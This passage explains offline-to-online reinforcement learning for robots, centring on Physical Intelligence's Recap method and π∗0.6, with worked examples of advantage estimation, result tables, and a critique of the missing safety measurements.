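Levine and colleagues call the need for online interaction one of the biggest obstacles to wider use of reinforcement learning. Starting from an offline policy reduces that need but does not remove it. The August and October experiments used a million steps of practice per task, which is 2,000 attempts if each lasts 500 steps. A real robot taking ten steps per second would need about 28 hours, plus time to reset the scene after each attempt.

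Nakamoto and colleagues measure the cost of practice by cumulative regret, which adds up how far each policy falls short of the best one:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − V_k(s)]

where V* is the value of the best policy, V_k is the value of the policy used in round k, and the sum is over all rounds. Suppose a landing drone succeeds 80 percent of the time after offline training, then drops to 30 percent for 100 flights before recovering. The drop causes 50 extra failed landings, even if the final policy is excellent.

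Li, Ni and colleagues report two measures for each design: the drop, which is how far the worst policy during practice fell below the offline starting point, and the gain, which is how far the best policy rose above it. The next table covers the 32 combinations in which the policy was stronger than the data. Both measures are averages on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Design | Drop | Gain |
|---|---|---|
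| New data only | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| New data only, after collecting 5,000 steps | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| New data only, with offline penalties | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Old and new data | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Old and new data, networks reset | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Old and new data, with offline penalties | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The design with the smallest drop also had the smallest gain, because its penalties prevent good changes as well as bad ones. Resetting the networks caused the largest drop and at best an average gain, at least where the pretrained policy was good. Results varied widely between tasks, so an engineer cannot rely on these averages for a particular robot.

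With less practice, designs with larger drops gained only slightly more. After 50,000 steps, the design with old data and offline penalties had a drop of 0.07 and a gain of 0.13. Collecting 5,000 steps first gave a drop of 0.33 and a gain of 0.17. If a robot can practise only briefly, the design with old data and offline penalties is probably the better choice.

A drop in return doesn't measure how many accidents occurred, because with a reward only for success, an arm that gently misses an object scores the same as one that smashes it. The earlier LS3 experiments counted violations during practice. On the two-jointed arm, AWAC, which had first learned offline, violated the constraint in about four times as many episodes as LS3. These results show that offline training followed by unrestricted practice can be dangerous, but not how many violations the offline training prevented, because the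 tests didn't include an agent that started from scratch.

Despite these risks, online learning lets the agent correct false values, such as the overestimate for lunging in the earlier example. The agent corrects values only for the actions it tries, and each mistaken action may cause a failure. For example, it may destroy a drone while learning that a fast approach is worth less than the critic estimated.

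Practice can also take an agent well beyond what it learned from the recordings. In the August experiments, several algorithms went from almost no success on a four-cube task to 99 percent or more. But on the hardest four-cube task, seven of the eight versions tested still had a success rate of zero after a million steps, and the eighth reached 2.4 percent. If neither the recordings nor the agent's own attempts contain enough successes, the critic has too little to learn from, which is the sparse-reward problem the demonstrations were meant to solve.

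## Household robots trained on demonstrations, then on their own attempts

Most of the experiments on online fine-tuning took place in simulators, where dropping an object does no damage. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, had real robots practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Its engineers trained the controller offline, let it run, and used the results to train it offline again. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call this method Recap and the controller π∗0.6. They published a revised version at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026.

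The controller is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and outputs a sequence of actions. A four-billion-parameter model processes the images and text, and a smaller flow-based network generates the movements. In the experiments, the controller moved two arms on a fixed mount at 50 actions per second, using images from three cameras.

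### One round of Recap

The method has five steps:

1. The engineers pretrain a value function and a policy with offline reinforcement learning, on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, which is ordinary behavioural cloning.
3. The robot attempts the task. It makes some attempts alone, while in others an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot errs.
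4. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
5. The engineers retrain the value function and then the policy on all the data collected for that task.

Steps 3 to 5 can repeat. Each time, both networks start again from their pretrained versions, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift over several rounds. A round of retraining took about 200 hours on average on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip.

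Each update uses a fixed dataset, but the dataset grows between updates, so this is "growing" rather than "pure" batch learning. The new data include the robot's own mistakes and an expert's recoveries from them. The original demonstrations rarely contain either, which is why errors compound in a policy trained only to imitate them.

### Measuring whether an action helped

The reward is −1 for every step before the last. The last step's reward is 0 if the attempt succeeds and a large penalty, −C, if it fails. The value function V(o) predicts the total reward from an observation o to the end of the attempt. If the attempt will succeed, V(o) is roughly minus the number of steps left.

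To train V, the algorithm adds up the rewards recorded after each observation. It sorts these totals into 201 ranges and trains the network to predict the right range. This method doesn't use a Bellman equation or search for the best action, so it avoids the runaway estimates of the lunging robot.

However, V describes how well the people and earlier policies that produced the data did, not how well a better policy would do. As in the maze with the small prize, this estimate supports only one round of improvement, so Recap collects new data to get further rounds. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could do better in principle, but they found their simpler estimate very reliable.

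The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than expected:

A = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

For the robot's own attempts, N is 50 steps, or one second. This quantity is the original reward plus a change in potential, as in the remedy for the circling bicycle, with V as the potential and no discounting. Nobody had to write a formula for progress towards a finished espresso, because the algorithm learned one from recordings and success labels.

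### One failed espresso

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the company's announcement of the method, gives an example of a mistake whose effects appear late. The robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it into the machine.

Some invented numbers show how Recap can find the mistake. Suppose an attempt has about 5,000 steps left after the grasp, and C is 10,000. With a straight grip 90 percent of attempts succeed, so the value after the grasp is

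0.9 × (−5,000) + 0.1 × (−15,000) = −6,000

With a tilted grip, only half of the attempts succeed, and the value is −10,000. If the robot uses each grip half of the time and grasping takes 50 steps, the value before the grasp is −8,050. The tilted grasp then has an advantage of −50 − 10,000 + 8,050 = −2,000, and the straight grasp has an advantage of +2,000.

The failed attempt alone could not show this, because every step in it, including the sensible ones, leads to failure. The value function has to learn from many attempts that tilted grips tend to fail, and the tilt has to be visible in the camera images.

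Next, the robot pushes the portafilter against the machine without making progress. The value hardly changes, so each second of pushing has an advantage of about −50. If the robot then drops the portafilter, a person marks the attempt as a failure.

The algorithm then labels each action positive or negative. It usually sets the threshold so that about 40 percent of the actions in the robot's own attempts count as positive. The figure was only about 10 percent for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow. The tilted grasp and most of the pushing would probably be negative.

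In another attempt, an operator might take over after the tilted grasp, put the portafilter down and pick it up properly. Recap labels all of the operator's actions as positive, whatever the value function predicts. The robot learns how to recover from a bad grip from these corrections, and learns to avoid one from the negative label on the original grasp. Amin and colleagues concede that operators do not always act optimally and that taking over disrupts the task.

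### Conditioning instead of a policy gradient

A policy gradient method such as PPO would use the advantages to make good actions more probable and bad ones less so. This requires the probability the policy assigns to each action, which is hard to calculate for a flow-based policy. Weighted cloning, as in implicit Q-learning, avoids that calculation but gives bad actions very little weight, so it learns little from failures.

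Recap instead trains the policy to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with their labels as part of the input. The text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" comes before each chunk of actions. When the robot is running, the engineers always supply the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that followed this label in training.

Suppose half of the recorded grasps are straight and half are tilted, and 80 percent of the straight grasps and 10 percent of the tilted ones are labeled positive. A policy that simply imitates the recordings would grasp straight half of the time. A policy conditioned on the positive label would grasp straight about 89 percent of the time, because straight grasps make up 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) of the positive examples.

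The engineers can strengthen the effect by using

π_new(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · [π(a | o, positive) / π(a | o)]^β

Setting β to 1 gives the conditioned policy, and raising it to 2 increases the share of straight grasps in the example to about 98 percent. One network supplies both probabilities, because training omits the label 30 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues warn that a high β can make the robot's movements too aggressive, and they mainly adjust the threshold instead.

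After deployment, Recap is less affected by lucky recordings than the decision transformer is, because only luck within the 50 steps affects an action's advantage. During pretraining, it calculates the advantage from the outcome of the whole demonstration, which takes less computation but is noisier.

### What the robots achieved

Amin and colleagues report success rate and throughput (successful completions per hour). The "corrected" attempts in the table are those in which an operator could take over.

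| Task | Time limit | Data | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 autonomous attempts per round | 2 | Over 90 percent success after one round; throughput up 50 percent after two |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 autonomous and 287 corrected attempts | Not stated | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | 600 seconds | 600 autonomous and 360 corrected attempts per round | 2 | About 90 percent success at folding and at labelling; throughput doubled in the second round |
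| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 autonomous and 429 corrected attempts | 1 | Over 90 percent success; throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |

Box throughput fell after the first round, then rose well above its starting point in the second, so more experience did not always help immediately.

Physical Intelligence's claims about making espresso do not quite agree. The company writes in its announcement that experience on the robot more than doubled both the throughput and the success rate. If so, the earlier success rate was below 50 percent, and a final rate above 90 percent would mean that failures fell at least fivefold. The paper reports a smaller drop in failures, of about half.

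Another experiment targeted a single fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The engineers laid out the shirt in a way that often led the robot to make this mistake, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues write that it learned this without any human corrections, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment.

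### Pretraining or practice?

The tests compared four models: the ordinary π0.6, which learned by imitation; π∗0.6 after offline pretraining; π∗0.6 after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task; and the final π∗0.6. The doubled throughput is the gain from the third model to the fourth. Offline pretraining and the initial demonstrations cannot explain this gain, because the third model already had both.

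That gain still combines the effects of autonomous attempts, corrections and success labels. In the 2026 version, Amin and colleagues removed the autonomous attempts, and the robot did worse on T-shirts and shorts. This suggests that corrections alone are not enough, but the result is hard to interpret because they also say the main experiment on that task used no corrections.

The contribution of offline reinforcement learning in pretraining is less certain. Amin and colleagues found that it improved performance before any practice and made later fine-tuning on demonstrations work better. But they did not take the ordinary π0.6 model through the same rounds of practice with advantage labels, so the final robots might have done nearly as well without it. They also did not test a robot whose operators had spent the same time recording more demonstrations.

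On T-shirts and shorts, Recap also did much better than weighted cloning and a version of PPO trained on the same robot data. Weighted cloning succeeded reasonably often but produced slow movements. PPO needed very small updates to stay stable on old attempts. Both alternatives started from the ordinary π0.6, so their weaker results may partly reflect the different pretraining.

### The remaining human work and the missing safety tests

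A success label was enough here, without task-specific hints in the reward, but people still had to define success. For laundry, annotators judged qualities such as how neatly the robot folded and placed each item, then combined these judgments into a single label. The definition affected what the robot learned. In the collar experiment, the robot reliably learned to fold the collar face up once the label required it. People also reset the scene and supplied the corrections.

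Recap has no separate safety cost, cost limit or safe set. Its failure rate is a poor measure of harm. Most box assembly failures happened because the robot ran out of time, and in the espresso test, taking more than 200 seconds counted as a failure, just like spilling the coffee. A robot that narrowly missed someone's hand and finished on time would count as a success. Because every step reduces the return by 1, a risky movement that saves time can receive a positive label.

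Amin and colleagues do not report how often the robots broke things, hit something or used too much force, or whether such events became rarer with practice. The results therefore do not show whether halving the failures made the robots safer.

The long demonstrations do not settle the matter either. In the paper, a robot made espresso for 13 hours. The announcement describes a run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., and robots that folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. As in the cooling trial, even a run without accidents would prove little. If each box carried a 5 percent risk of an accident, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of assembling all 59 without one.

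The company also chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it measured each final policy in the setting where the robot had practised. A robot that works well with one espresso machine may do worse in another kitchen.

### Practising only the hardest part

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes a faster way to fix one difficult movement than retraining a large model. The large model stays frozen during practice while a much smaller actor and critic learn online.

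Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, explain how the parts fit together. Before practice, they train a small network to compress the large model's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A second network has to reconstruct the original description from it, so the token must keep most of the information. The actor receives this token and the chunk of actions ã that the large model proposes, and learns to choose a chunk a that maximises

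Q(s, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

This resembles TD3+BC, except that the policy stays near the large model's proposal instead of a recorded action. The critic starts untrained and first learns from attempts by the large model. Keeping the pretrained policy and replacing its critic also worked well in the simulated tests of online fine-tuning.

A person decides when the small actor takes over, marks the result as a success or failure, and can correct the robot. The robots practised driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, excluding resets and other overhead.

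Practice made the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast and raised the success rate on a difficult screw task from 20 to 65 percent. Half of the final Ethernet insertions were faster than any human demonstration. The median final insertion took 66 steps, or about 1.3 seconds, compared with 146 steps for human operators and 228 for the original model. Two earlier methods that choose one action at a time instead of chunks failed to learn the task. Removing the penalty for deviating from the proposal reduced performance more than removing any other part tested.

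The robot also found a technique that nobody had demonstrated. If the plug did not go in at once, the robot kept pressing and wiggled the connector. This is useful with an Ethernet cable but could damage something more fragile. The reward does not distinguish between useful and damaging pressing. Xu and colleagues measured speed and success, not contact forces or damage.

In April, the company reported a way to transfer what specialised robots had learned to one general model. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained this model on demonstrations, failures and attempts by robots that had already practised with reinforcement learning. The training data include labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so users can prompt the model for fast, careful work, much as a Recap policy is prompted for a positive advantage. Ai and colleagues report that the model matched the specialised robots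 at tasks such as making espresso, without further training on each task. The method still relies on practice, since some of the training data came from robots that had practised.

### Outside attempts to reproduce and compare

Independent evidence about Recap is still limited. In April 2026, the open-source project RLinf added its own version of the method. RLinf's *RECAP* describes how to train a value function on existing recordings, estimate advantages and improve the older π0.5 model without new attempts. Other researchers can now use the offline part, but RLinf's version does not reproduce the company's cycle of deployment and retraining.

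Because the official code was not available, *RePO-VLA* (2026), a paper on a rival method, used that version for a comparison on a Dobot robot. Both methods started from π0.5 and had equal amounts of recovery data and training, and the evaluation was blind. The test covered only Recap's offline learning, and the paper does not claim that either method is better overall.

Recap was trained on the robot's ordinary attempts, in which severe failures were less common. For the rival method, researchers deliberately made objects slip or moved them out of place, then recorded how to recover. This gives the policy more examples of dangerous situations, but someone has to create those situations safely.
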